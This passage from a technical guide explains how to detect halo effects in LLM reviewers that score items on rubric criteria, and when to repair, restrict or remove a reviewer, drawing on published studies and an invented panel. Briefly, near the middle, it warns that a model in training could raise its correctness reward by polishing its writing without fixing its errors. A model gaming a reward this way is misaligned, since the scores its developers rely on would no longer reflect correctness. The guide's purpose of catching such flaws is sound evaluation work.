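If experts score the same items on the same criteria, the correlations between their scores on different criteria show how closely those qualities go together. For example, when the experts' correctness and clarity scores correlate at 0.5 but a reviewer's correlate at 0.9, the reviewer is probably merging two qualities that experts can tell apart, and so lacks discriminant validity.

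The comparison depends on which people the model is compared with. In the data behind *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, three experts and five crowd workers rated each news summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts distinguished between the four criteria, but the crowd workers rated them almost interchangeably, so a model with strong halo would look normal next to the crowd workers.

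Random error also gets in the way, because it lowers every correlation and can make halo look milder than it is. A standard correction uses how well each criterion's scores agree with themselves when the reviewer scores the items again:

$$\frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two criteria, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations between repeated scores on the same criterion. If two criteria correlate at 0.72 and repeated scores on each correlate at 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.9. The experts' scores should get the same correction, with two experts in place of two calls. Opinions that only one expert holds then count as error, so the two corrected figures are only roughly comparable.

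### Removing overall quality

A developer can also remove the part of each score that overall quality explains, and check whether the remainders still move together. With a trusted overall score $g$ for each item, the remaining correlation is

$$r_{12 \cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}\,r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1g}^2)(1-r_{2g}^2)}}$$

where $r_{1g}$ and $r_{2g}$ are the correlations of the two criterion scores with the overall score. Suppose both are 0.8. If the criterion scores correlate with each other at 0.7, the remaining correlation is only 0.17, so overall quality accounts for most of the link. If they correlate at 0.9, the remaining correlation is 0.72, which suggests strong halo.

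The overall score has to come from a source other than the reviewer. If the developer subtracts the average of the reviewer's own two scores, the two remainders are always exact opposites, and their correlation is −1 whether or not there is halo. The overall score should also be accurate, because any real quality it doesn't reflect stays in both remainders and looks like halo. Even with a perfectly accurate overall score, the remainders can be correlated without halo, because some criteria, such as grammar and spelling, are closely related.

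Sunkavalli used a more elaborate version of this method in the essay audit. The many-facet Rasch model described earlier predicted a score for every competency of every essay. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores, divided by the expected size of that difference. Sunkavalli measured each reviewer's halo by correlating the reviewer's residuals for each of the ten pairs of competencies, then averaging the ten correlations.

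The twelve reviewers' halo values ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 on the Portuguese essays, with a mean of 0.26. The raw correlations between their competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Much of the raw correlation therefore came from real differences between essays. Halo had little to do with severity. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the average score closest to the human one but the most halo, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest reviewer, had a halo value of only 0.20.

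Whether models had more halo than people depended on how the comparison was set up. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the models seemed to have more halo, with a value of 0.26 on Portuguese essays, while trained raters averaged about 0.15 on two sets of English essays. Because the languages, essays and criteria all differed, Sunkavalli then had eleven of the models score the English essays on the raters' criteria and fitted the models' and raters' scores together.

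| English essays | Models' halo (median) | Models' range | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. In neither set did any model have more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people.

The people's own values had risen from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although only the fit had changed and their scores were the same. This is probably because, when two people are fitted alone, their scores largely determine each essay's estimated quality. Adding eleven models to the fit moves that estimate towards the models' view. A person who likes an essay more than the models do then has positive residuals on every criterion, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or people have more halo. A developer should compare residual correlations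 only when they come from the same items and the same fit.

This method also misses any halo effect that all the reviewers share, because the Rasch model treats shared error as part of an essay's quality and the error does not appear in the residuals.

### Damaging one criterion at a time

An experiment avoids most of these problems. The developer takes a good item, makes a copy that is worse on only one criterion, and has the reviewer score both versions on every criterion. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) used this design to test earlier models. The researchers decided beforehand which criteria each kind of damage should affect, and human annotators checked these decisions.

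To damage the correctness of a research proposal, the developer might replace a suitable statistical test with an unsuitable one and keep the wording equally smooth. To damage clarity, the developer might leave abbreviations undefined and split related points across distant paragraphs while keeping every claim. *Leakage* measures how much of the damage spreads to the other criterion:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{unintended fall}}{\text{intended fall}}$$

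In the invented panel, the developer damages several strong proposals in both ways and averages how far A's and E's scores fall:

| Reviewer (invented) | What the developer damaged | Fall in correctness | Fall in clarity | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correctness | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| A | Clarity | 0.5 | 3 | 0.17 |
| E | Correctness | 4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| E | Clarity | 3 | 3.5 | 0.86 |

Both reviewers' correctness scores fall by 4 points when the proposal contains a real error, so E notices errors as well as A does. But E also takes 3 points off correctness when a proposal is merely hard to read, so its two scores nearly duplicate each other. They could still help rank proposals by overall quality, but they are of little use for telling whether a weak proposal is wrong or badly written.

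Some damage affects two criteria. Deleting the description of the control group, for example, makes a study's design less sound and also leaves the reader unsure what the researchers plan to do, so both scores should fall. One criterion can also include another, so a score for "overall soundness" should fall whenever correctness does. To estimate how much leakage to expect, the developer can have a few experts score the damaged copies too. If the experts' clarity scores fall by 1 point when their correctness scores fall by 4, the developer should expect a leakage of 0.25, and only leakage well above that suggests halo.

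Leakage measured on a single item is unreliable because scores are noisy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* put the margin of error on a single score at about 1.2 points, which makes it about 1.7 points for the difference between two scores. A fall of 0.5 on one proposal is therefore too small to distinguish from noise. Averaging over 50 proposals shrinks the margin to about 0.24. The developer should average the falls before dividing, because a single item with a tiny intended fall can produce a very large ratio.

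As in the test of discrimination, the set should include harmlessly edited copies, so that the developer can subtract any drop in score that those edits cause. Results for harsh reviewers need extra care. D gave the strong proposals only 4s and 5s for correctness, which left no room for a large drop. D's leakage could therefore look too low or too high, depending on which criterion reached the bottom of the scale first.

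The developer can also run the experiment in the other direction, by improving only the writing of a proposal that contains a serious error. If the correctness score rises, a model in training could earn a higher reward for correctness by improving its writing without fixing its mistakes.

### When one call scores five criteria

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found extreme overlap between criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. In a single call, each of four reviewer models compared an answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted the verdicts to a five-point scale.

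The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, but in one of the experiment's settings, the rank correlation, averaged across the four reviewers, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. One could have reconstructed most of the correctness ranking from the style scores alone.

Halo is probably only part of the reason the criteria's scores were correlated. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that much weaker is worse at nearly everything. The rubric also linked correctness and conciseness directly, since its definition of each included a note that short answers typically score higher. Without experts' scores on the same answers, the correlations do not show how much of the overlap was a mistake.

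Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the criterion scores explained the overall verdicts. They used a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one number from several others:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on answer $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the prediction misses. The share of the variance that the regression explains is

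$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. Suppose a reviewer gives four answers overall verdicts of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the regression predicts 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared distances from the average of 3 add up to 10. $R^2$ is therefore 0.9, and 10 percent of the variance is unexplained.

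The researchers also fitted a second version with squares and products of the criterion scores, in case a reviewer combined the scores in a more complex way, such as by ignoring style whenever an answer was wrong. This version explained at most about 4 percentage points more. The table uses whichever version fitted better.

| Reviewer | Variance in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
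| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For the worst reviewer, the five criterion scores explain almost none of the variance in the overall verdict from the same call. Some of the unexplained variance could arise even if the reviewer followed the rubric, because the prompt asked reviewers to decide how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand. A regression with one set of weights for all questions treats those legitimate changes as error. The researchers also could not extract between 8 and 40 percent of DeepSeek's criterion verdicts, depending on the setting, and entered them as "no preference", which may have added to the unexplained variance.

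The more recent *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer link. It had 21 models compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, with a separate call for each quality, and also choose the better answer overall. A regression on the separate judgements predicted about 82 percent of the overall choices. This isn't directly comparable with Feuer and colleagues' figures, because guessing would get half of the choices right and a regression on 87 qualities can explain more than one on five. Still, it suggests that newer models' overall choices follow from qualities they can judge one at a time.

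The models weighted the criteria differently. In one example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. Yet all 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers on insight rated the first more insightful. An overall verdict therefore depends on how the model weights the criteria, which may not be how the developer would weight them.

Even a perfect rubric may not fully explain a reviewer's verdicts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained directly on people's choices with models that used only criteria someone could write down or check with a program. These criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in areas such as law and journalism, but only 61 to 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. A reviewer of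 research proposals might therefore have good reasons for a verdict that no listed criterion covers, so a large unexplained share is a reason to examine the verdicts more closely before deciding whether to reject the reviewer.

### Scoring one criterion per call

The usual remedy for halo is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that the model cannot see its other scores. When a model writes five scores in one answer, it may keep the later ones consistent with the earlier ones.

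Joint scoring has other side effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the criteria in a prompt, using six criteria for stories and four for summaries. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests, each of which covered one model and one criterion. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had three models score a description of a new business on ten criteria, jointly and separately, and many of the scores differed significantly between the two methods. The researchers recommend separate calls when the criteria need to be independent. Their test used only one description, and neither result shows which scores are more accurate.

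The best direct evidence that separate calls reduce halo comes from the essay audit. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models rescore 125 Portuguese essays, with one call for each of the five competencies. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six reviewers improved. Sunkavalli added this experiment after the planned part of the study and didn't include any expensive models. But the same models scored the same essays both ways, so differences between essays or reviewers can't explain the fall.

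In the largest recent test, less halo did not mean better agreement with people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs, with all five criteria in one call or one criterion per call, and with or without a written explanation before each verdict.

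The researchers used macro-F1 to measure agreement with the human verdicts. For each of the three possible verdicts, F1 combines how often the reviewer was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when the humans had. Macro-F1 averages the three scores, so a reviewer can't do well by always choosing the most common verdict. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4 out of 100 with one joint call and no explanations.

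| Change in method | Average change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| From joint to separate calls, without explanations | −0.2 |
| From joint to separate calls, with explanations | −3.0 |
| Adding explanations to joint calls | +1.4 |
| Adding explanations to separate calls | −1.5 |

Separate calls made almost no difference on average without explanations, but they made all twelve models worse when the models also gave explanations. Adding explanations to separate calls lowered macro-F1 most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points, and hardly at all on naturalness and overall quality. The gain from adding explanations to joint calls came largely from three weak models that began to give more readable verdicts, while six of the other nine got worse.

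One possible reason for the loss is that people usually saw no difference on these criteria. They called 72 percent of the pairs a tie on truthfulness and 95 percent a tie on safety, while the models chose ties far less often. A model that has to write about truthfulness alone may search until it finds some difference and then treat it as decisive. Consistent with this, the models' explanations were twice as long in separate calls (about 65 words instead of 33), and less of their content was supported by the explanations people wrote. Mikhailov and colleagues did not test whether this causes the loss.

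The study is limited as evidence here because the models compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer. Also, only one person judged each pair, on all five criteria in one sitting. If that person's verdicts had a halo effect, a reviewer with a similar halo effect would agree with them more than a reviewer without one. The person preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10 percent of the pairs.

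Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found. That may be true of a benchmark, but training depends on the individual scores, and a stable ranking of models doesn't show that those scores were stable.

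For single scores, the most careful comparison is Rao and Callison-Burch's. They used three fast, low-priced models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to score nine sets of items with human labels. Each model scored the items once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in one call. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed accuracy within 5 percentage points, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a significant difference:

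| Items | Reviewer | Accuracy with one criterion per call | Change with the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% | +5.9 points |
| Essays by language learners | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% | +6.1 points |
| Long answers to everyday questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.6% | −5.3 points |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6% | −4.5 points |

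Only the two gains on essays remained significant after the researchers' main correction for 27 comparisons. Those gains may have more to do with severity than with halo. Accuracy here means matching the human level exactly, and Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels too low with separate calls but 1.05 levels too low with the whole rubric. A reviewer that becomes less harsh will match more human scores even if it separates the criteria no better. Luna's accuracy rose from 13 to 31 percent on syntax but fell from 45 to 33 percent on cohesion.

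Changing the method still changed 24 percent of Luna's verdicts on individual criteria. Repeating the whole-rubric call on a sample of the items changed 14 percent. Some of the remaining difference could come from an update to the model, because the two sets of runs were eight days apart.

### How halo can fall while accuracy stays the same

These results are compatible because a score with halo can be as accurate as one without it. If clear proposals tend to be correct, a reviewer that lets clarity influence its correctness score is using evidence of correctness.

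The earlier model shows the size of this effect once it includes noise. Suppose a reviewer forms a noisy impression of each quality, with as much variance from noise as from real differences, and the noise in the two impressions is independent. Its correctness score is its impression of correctness plus $\ell$ times its impression of clarity. If the two qualities have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between this score and true correctness is

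$$\frac{1 + \ell\rho}{\sqrt{2(1+\ell^2) + 2\ell\rho}}$$

| Leakage | Accuracy when the qualities correlate at 0.6 | Accuracy when they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

When the qualities are related, moderate leakage makes the correctness score slightly more accurate, and leakage as high as E's does no harm. Reducing E's leakage to zero would leave its agreement with experts almost unchanged, but it would widen the gap between E's two scores. With a leakage of 0.87, that gap is only 13 percent as wide as it would be without leakage, and rounding to whole points would remove much of what is left.

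The last column shows why halo can still be dangerous. Halo helps only when correctness and clarity go together, as they do in work by people who understand their subject. Training can break that link, because a model can learn to write clearly much faster than it learns to be right. The accuracy of a reviewer like E would then fall from 0.71 to 0.53, while a reviewer without leakage would stay at 0.71. The damage test reveals this risk because it deliberately separates the two qualities. They still go together in existing items, so a test on those items would miss it.

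A reviewer can separate the criteria well and still score one of them badly. The two models in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* scored each criterion in its own call. The researchers examined the models' internal activity just before each score and found a different set of signals for each criterion, so the models were not using one notion of quality for everything. Yet their fluency scores, as described earlier, agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

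The problem lay partly in how the models turned what they had detected into a score. The researchers trained a simple program to predict the experts' ratings from the fluency signals, which raised agreement on fluency from below zero to 0.56 for one model and 0.60 for the other. Part of this gain may come from recognising the article, because the program had learned from experts' ratings of other summaries, including some of the same news articles. Separate calls alone would not have fixed these scores, because the models were already scoring each criterion in its own call.

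### What separate calls cost

If each call covers one criterion, the number of calls is the product of the numbers of items, reviewers, criteria and repeats. Five reviewers scoring 10,000 proposals once on four criteria make 200,000 calls this way, or 50,000 if each call covers the whole rubric. Cao and colleagues' design took 182.7 million calls to cover 50,013 pairs of answers, 21 models, 87 qualities and both orders of each pair.

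Scoring each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch made 5,003 requests per model with separate calls, 4.9 times the 1,021 they made with the whole rubric, but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost came from the text the models wrote, and a model has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for instructions that many requests repeat. Without that discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.4 times as much as its joint ones. For long items, separate calls are likely to add more to the cost, because each one has to include the whole item again.

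To decide between scoring each criterion in a separate call and scoring them all in one, a developer can score a sample both ways with each reviewer and compare leakage and AUC on every criterion. If separate calls reduce a reviewer's leakage without lowering its AUC, they are the better choice, especially when the scores will be used to train a model. If AUC drops, asking for scores without explanations is worth trying first, because Mikhailov and colleagues found almost no loss in that setting. A compromise that uses fewer calls is to score the most important criterion, such as correctness, in its own call and the rest together. One call for the whole rubric is usually enough when only an overall ranking of existing items matters.

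## Deciding which reviewers to remove

A reviewer that fails a check may still be worth keeping, because the fault may lie in the prompt or affect only one criterion. A developer has three possible responses, and it makes sense to try them in this order:

1. Repair the prompt and rerun the reviewer.
2. Drop the reviewer's scores on the criterion that failed.
3. Drop the reviewer.

Removal comes last because a smaller panel averages out less private error. Suppose four of five reviewers have independent private errors of equal variance. Dropping the fifth makes the average more accurate only if its private error has more than 2.25 times that variance, so a slightly worse reviewer is still worth keeping.

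Repair works best when the developer can name the fault. A flat reviewer may need a better scale, and one with halo may need a separate call for each criterion. Rewriting the prompt without a specific fault in mind is less promising. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing chatbots. While building it, the team had models judge 108 answers on two groups of related criteria and revised the prompts over three rounds, adding stricter definitions, examples and checking steps. The best agreement with human annotators fell by about a fifth for one group and hardly changed for the other. When a criterion had its own prompt, the best kappa rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.56 for empathy and from 0.34 to 0.38 for verbosity, although part of the gain may have come from a change in which model did best.

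Dropping a reviewer's scores on one criterion makes sense when its scores on the others are sound. Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026), in *Little Brains, Big Feats*, screened twelve reviewers for a Russian question-answering system. Gemma 3 4B's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the average of all twelve, but the correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which means that the supplied documents support the answer.

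### Setting the cutoffs in advance

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down the cutoffs and the number of repairs allowed for each reviewer. Otherwise the developer could easily move a cutoff to keep a favourite model, or rewrite a prompt until the reviewer passes by luck.

Suppose the cutoff is an AUC of 0.80 and a reviewer's true AUC is 0.75. With 50 good and 50 weak probe items, the reviewer has about a 15 percent chance of passing. If the developer tries three prompts, each with a true AUC of 0.75, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 39 percent. Requiring the successful prompt to pass again on fresh items lowers the chance of a mistaken pass to about 6 percent.

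A cutoff also needs to be stricter when reviewers are tested on fewer items. In the Singapore tool, three candidate reviewers score a sample that people have labelled, and only those with a macro-F1 above 0.5 take part in the final vote. If none passes, the tool sensibly withholds the automatic score. But random guessing has a macro-F1 of about 0.5 when two labels are equally common. Users in the tool's pilot labelled about 40 outputs across four applications, or roughly ten per application. With ten items split evenly between two labels, a reviewer guessing at random would pass 38 percent of the time, and at least one of three such reviewers would pass 76 percent of the time.

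Tan and colleagues present the cutoff as a local quality check that users can change. Their annotators saw a model's suggested label before choosing their own, which may have made the human labels agree more with the models'. A developer who copies the design should hide the suggestions, at least for the items used to decide which reviewers stay.

### Applying the rules to the invented panel

The developer of the invented panel allows one repair per reviewer and sets three cutoffs: a tie rate of at most 40 percent, an AUC of at least 0.80 and leakage of at most 0.35. Six proposals were too few to decide anything, so the developer reruns the tests on 100 strong and 100 weak proposals that the reviewers have not scored before.

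| Reviewer (invented) | Tie rate | AUC | Highest leakage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.91 | 0.17 | Keep |
| B | 64% | 0.63 | – | Rerun with a finer scale |
| C | 11% | 0.54 | – | Drop |
| D | 18% | 0.90 | 0.20 | Keep |
| E | 13% | 0.89 | 0.88 | Rerun with one criterion per call |

D stays despite its harshness, which the developer can correct with anchor items.

C gets no rerun because the developer has no specific fault to repair.

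For B, the developer allows half points and describes what separates a 7 from an 8 and an 8 from a 9. On another fresh set, B's tie rate is 55 percent and its AUC is 0.66, so the developer drops it. The AUC matters as well as the tie rate, because a finer scale can break ties at random without making the scores more informative.

E now scores correctness and clarity in separate calls. Its highest leakage falls to 0.24 and its AUC for correctness is 0.88, so the developer keeps it for both criteria. If the leakage had stayed high, E would have scored only overall quality. The panel now consists of A, D and E.

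### A full case: the dental-coaching pipeline

DeShong and colleagues published a complete set of removal rules in October 2026. For their AI coach, they wanted a reviewer that could run on a university's own computers. Three of their five reviewers were candidates: Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Granite 4.2 30B. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, are larger, company-hosted models that served as the reference. The rubric's seven criteria were correctness, completeness, faithfulness, relevance, instruction following, safety and hallucination.

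| Stage | Written rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the criteria | Keep a criterion only if a rubric can define it, and leave checks against known facts to code |
| 2. Audit the scores | Repair, rerun or flag scores that are missing, off the scale, duplicated or constant |
| 3. Compare with the hosted models | Pass a local reviewer on a criterion if its agreement with the hosted models is not detectably different from their agreement with each other; keep it if it passes on at least four of seven |
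| 4. Test for favouritism | Flag a reviewer if it favours related models detectably more than a control reviewer does |
| 5. Test the final decision | Accept that one coach is better on a criterion only if every remaining local reviewer and at least one hosted one detect the difference, and none detects the opposite |
| 6. Compare with experts | Keep a reviewer if its agreement with experts is not detectably different from the experts' agreement with one another |

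In stage 1, the researchers dropped an eighth criterion, clinical accuracy, because its prompt overlapped too much with the correctness prompt. The stage 2 audit removed no reviewers, although it flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and Granite for giving every answer in some groups the same score.

Stage 3 was the main cut. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two hosted models and each local reviewer's average correlation with those two models. They then subtracted the hosted models' correlation from the local reviewer's average. A reviewer failed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was entirely below zero.

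| Criterion | Correlation between hosted models | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Granite 4.2 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.58 | +0.04 | −0.09 (fail) | −0.13 (fail) |
| Completeness | 0.52 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Faithfulness | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.20 (fail) |
| Relevance | 0.56 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.50 (fail) |
| Instruction following | 0.50 | −0.40 (fail) | +0.01 | −0.46 (fail) |
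| Safety | 0.34 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.22 (fail) |
| Hallucination | 0.51 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.36 (fail) |

The researchers kept Qwen and Gemma, which each passed on six criteria, and removed Granite, which passed on one. They set the cutoff of four criteria after seeing these results, but they point out that any cutoff from two to six would have led to the same decisions. Checking whether other cutoffs would change the decisions is a good fallback for a developer who forgot to fix one in advance.

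The researchers flagged Qwen's scores for instruction following and Gemma's for correctness, then ran stage 5 with and without them. The reviewers agreed that one coach followed instructions better only when the researchers ignored Qwen's scores for that criterion. This difference disappeared when the researchers also excluded answers that had broken off early. The two coaches did not differ on any other criterion under the stage 5 rule, so the researchers chose one for expert review partly because none of its answers had broken off.

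#### Why "no difference detected" is a weak test

The table shows that Gemma passed on relevance with a gap of 0.16 but failed on correctness with a smaller gap of 0.09. It passed on relevance because that estimate was less certain. The interval for relevance ran from −0.36 to +0.01, which just included zero, while the interval for correctness ran from −0.17 to −0.01.

The rule therefore makes it easier for a reviewer to pass when the sample is small. The width of a confidence interval is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers. If the researchers had used 40 answers in this stage instead of about 400 and found the same gaps, the intervals would have been about three times as wide, and Granite would have passed on all seven criteria. DeShong and colleagues state that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that two reviewers are equivalent, but under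 their rule a reviewer still passes when no difference is detected.

A better rule sets in advance how far a reviewer's agreement may fall below the hosted models' agreement, and passes the reviewer only if the whole interval lies above that limit. With a limit of 0.10, Qwen would pass on correctness and completeness, Gemma on faithfulness and safety, and Granite on nothing. About 400 answers were therefore too few to establish similarity on most criteria. Collecting more answers helps a good reviewer pass under this rule, but under the published rule it can only make passing harder for a reviewer with any real gap.

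#### Why agreement with the hosted models is not accuracy

No dental hygiene expert had graded any of the answers, so stage 6 was still only planned. The earlier stages show which local reviewers score like the hosted models, but not whether the hosted models' scores are right.

The two reviewers used to judge the local ones may not always be good judges themselves. Their safety scores correlated at only 0.34, so a local reviewer could match that agreement and still judge safety poorly. GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers that broke off early a slightly higher average score for completeness than other answers from the same coaches, 0.81 against 0.78. When scoring correctness and completeness, all five reviewers also compared each answer with a reference answer that Claude Sonnet 5 had written and nobody had checked, so an error in the reference could lead them all to the same wrong score.

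Judging reviewers by how often they agree with the others can also penalize the most careful one. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 121 of 400 answers, and in 39 of those no other reviewer did. It may have flagged claims too readily, or found errors that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues plan to give these answers to experts, which makes better use of the disagreement than removing the reviewer would.

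The pipeline met its stated aim of reducing the number of candidates before experts spent time on them. But if the experts see only the candidates that passed the screening, they can't tell if it removed a good one. A developer could also show the experts a few answers on which the rejected reviewer differed most from the others.

### Other published pipelines

The dental pipeline checks score distributions, but it does not test reviewers on items of known quality or measure leakage, where one criterion's score affects another. The Singapore tool tests reviewers against human labels and gives each custom criterion its own prompt, but its cutoff doesn't measure leakage either.

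Baturova and colleagues came close to a full test of discrimination. They built wrong answers by combining questions, answers and documents from different data sets, then measured how well each reviewer separated these from correct answers, how highly it scored the wrong ones, and how closely its scores followed the panel's average. They chose GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 8B and GLM-4.7, partly because they wanted the final three reviewers to come from different model families.

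The wrong answers were too easy to identify. Eight of the twelve reviewers had an F1 of 1.00 to two decimal places, and the lowest score was 0.94. The test could detect a very weak reviewer but could hardly rank the others, so agreement with the panel's average had more influence. That measure favours reviewers that share the panel's errors. The researchers did not test whether the reviewers scored each criterion separately.

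The final choice of reviewers also created a conflict of interest. Two of the three, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B, scored answers that included some by GPT-5 mini and some by a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. Those two systems received the highest average correctness scores in the study. The scores may be accurate, but a screen for favouritism like the one in the dental pipeline would have been useful.

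### The case for keeping every reviewer

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that developers often remove reviewers they should keep. The study used four benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Between 38 and 174 language models and reward models judged each benchmark. Li tested whether a panel of all the reviewers or only the most accurate ones gave better estimates of the probability that the first answer in a pair was the better one.

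Li used half of the pairs to estimate each reviewer's accuracy and to *calibrate* the combined result, which means adjusting the probabilities to match how often the panel was right. The other half tested the result, and Li repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. The main measure was log loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[z_t \ln p_t + (1-z_t)\ln(1-p_t)\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the first answer in pair $t$ is better and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the panel's probability that the first answer is better. Lower log loss is better. The loss is 0.11 when the panel gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives that answer 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily.

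| Benchmark | Reviewers | Log loss, all reviewers | Log loss, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel did better on all four benchmarks. It also beat the top three reviewers on all of them and the top ten on all but LLMBar. On JudgeBench, keeping only the best reviewer from each model family raised the loss from 0.016 to 0.019, so even related models added some information.

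#### Why a reliably wrong reviewer is useful

If a reviewer picks the better of two answers only 30 percent of the time, a developer who knows this can reverse its verdicts and be right 70 percent of the time. A reviewer that is right 50 percent of the time provides no information about which answer is better, and reversing its verdicts doesn't help.

Li puts this into a formula. If the reviewers' errors are independent, their accuracies are known and both answers are equally likely to be better, then the chance that the best possible combination picks the wrong answer is at most

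$$\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-\sum_k C_k}, \qquad C_k = -\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1-(2p_k-1)^2\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the accuracy of reviewer $k$. Because the formula squares the distance from one half, accuracies of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a $C_k$ of 0.087. An accuracy of 0.5 gives zero.

In practice, the developer has to estimate each reviewer's accuracy, and when it is near one half, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer is better or worse than chance. On LLMBar, two of the reviewers were right 41 and 45 percent of the time. An accuracy estimated on half of that benchmark, about 210 pairs, has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so 45 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Li suggests that these two reviewers explain why the top ten did as well as the full panel on LLMBar, and advises developers to filter out reviewers that are reliably below chance, even though in theory they are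 informative.

#### Doubts about the figures

The log losses are surprisingly low. On JudgeBench, a simple majority vote picked the better answer 70.4 percent of the time, yet its log loss after calibration was 0.023. The log loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on any pair where the panel favours the wrong answer, so an average of 0.023 means the panel was wrong on at most 3.3 percent of the pairs.

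Calibration changes only the probability assigned to each share of the votes, which normally could not reduce the error rate from 30 percent to 3 percent. It could if nearly all the better answers had the same label in the data, for example because they were listed first. The calibrated panel could then do well by almost always choosing that label. If this happened, we can learn little about the reviewers from the differences in the table. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these figures, but a developer should check the balance of the labels before relying on the figures.

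#### Why the result does not carry over to averaged scores

Li's result concerns verdicts on pairs, needs labelled data for calibration, and is meant to produce good probabilities. A developer who instead takes a plain average of scores to get scalar labels can't reverse the scores of a reviewer that is reliably wrong, because the average gives every reviewer the same positive weight.

Suppose three reviewers each give a score equal to the item's quality plus an independent error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. The average of the three has a correlation of 0.87 with quality. Adding a fourth reviewer changes it as follows:

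| Fourth reviewer | Correlation of the average with quality |
|---|---|
| As good as the others | 0.89 |
| Gives every item the same score | 0.87 |
| Scores vary as much as the others' but are unrelated to quality | 0.80 |
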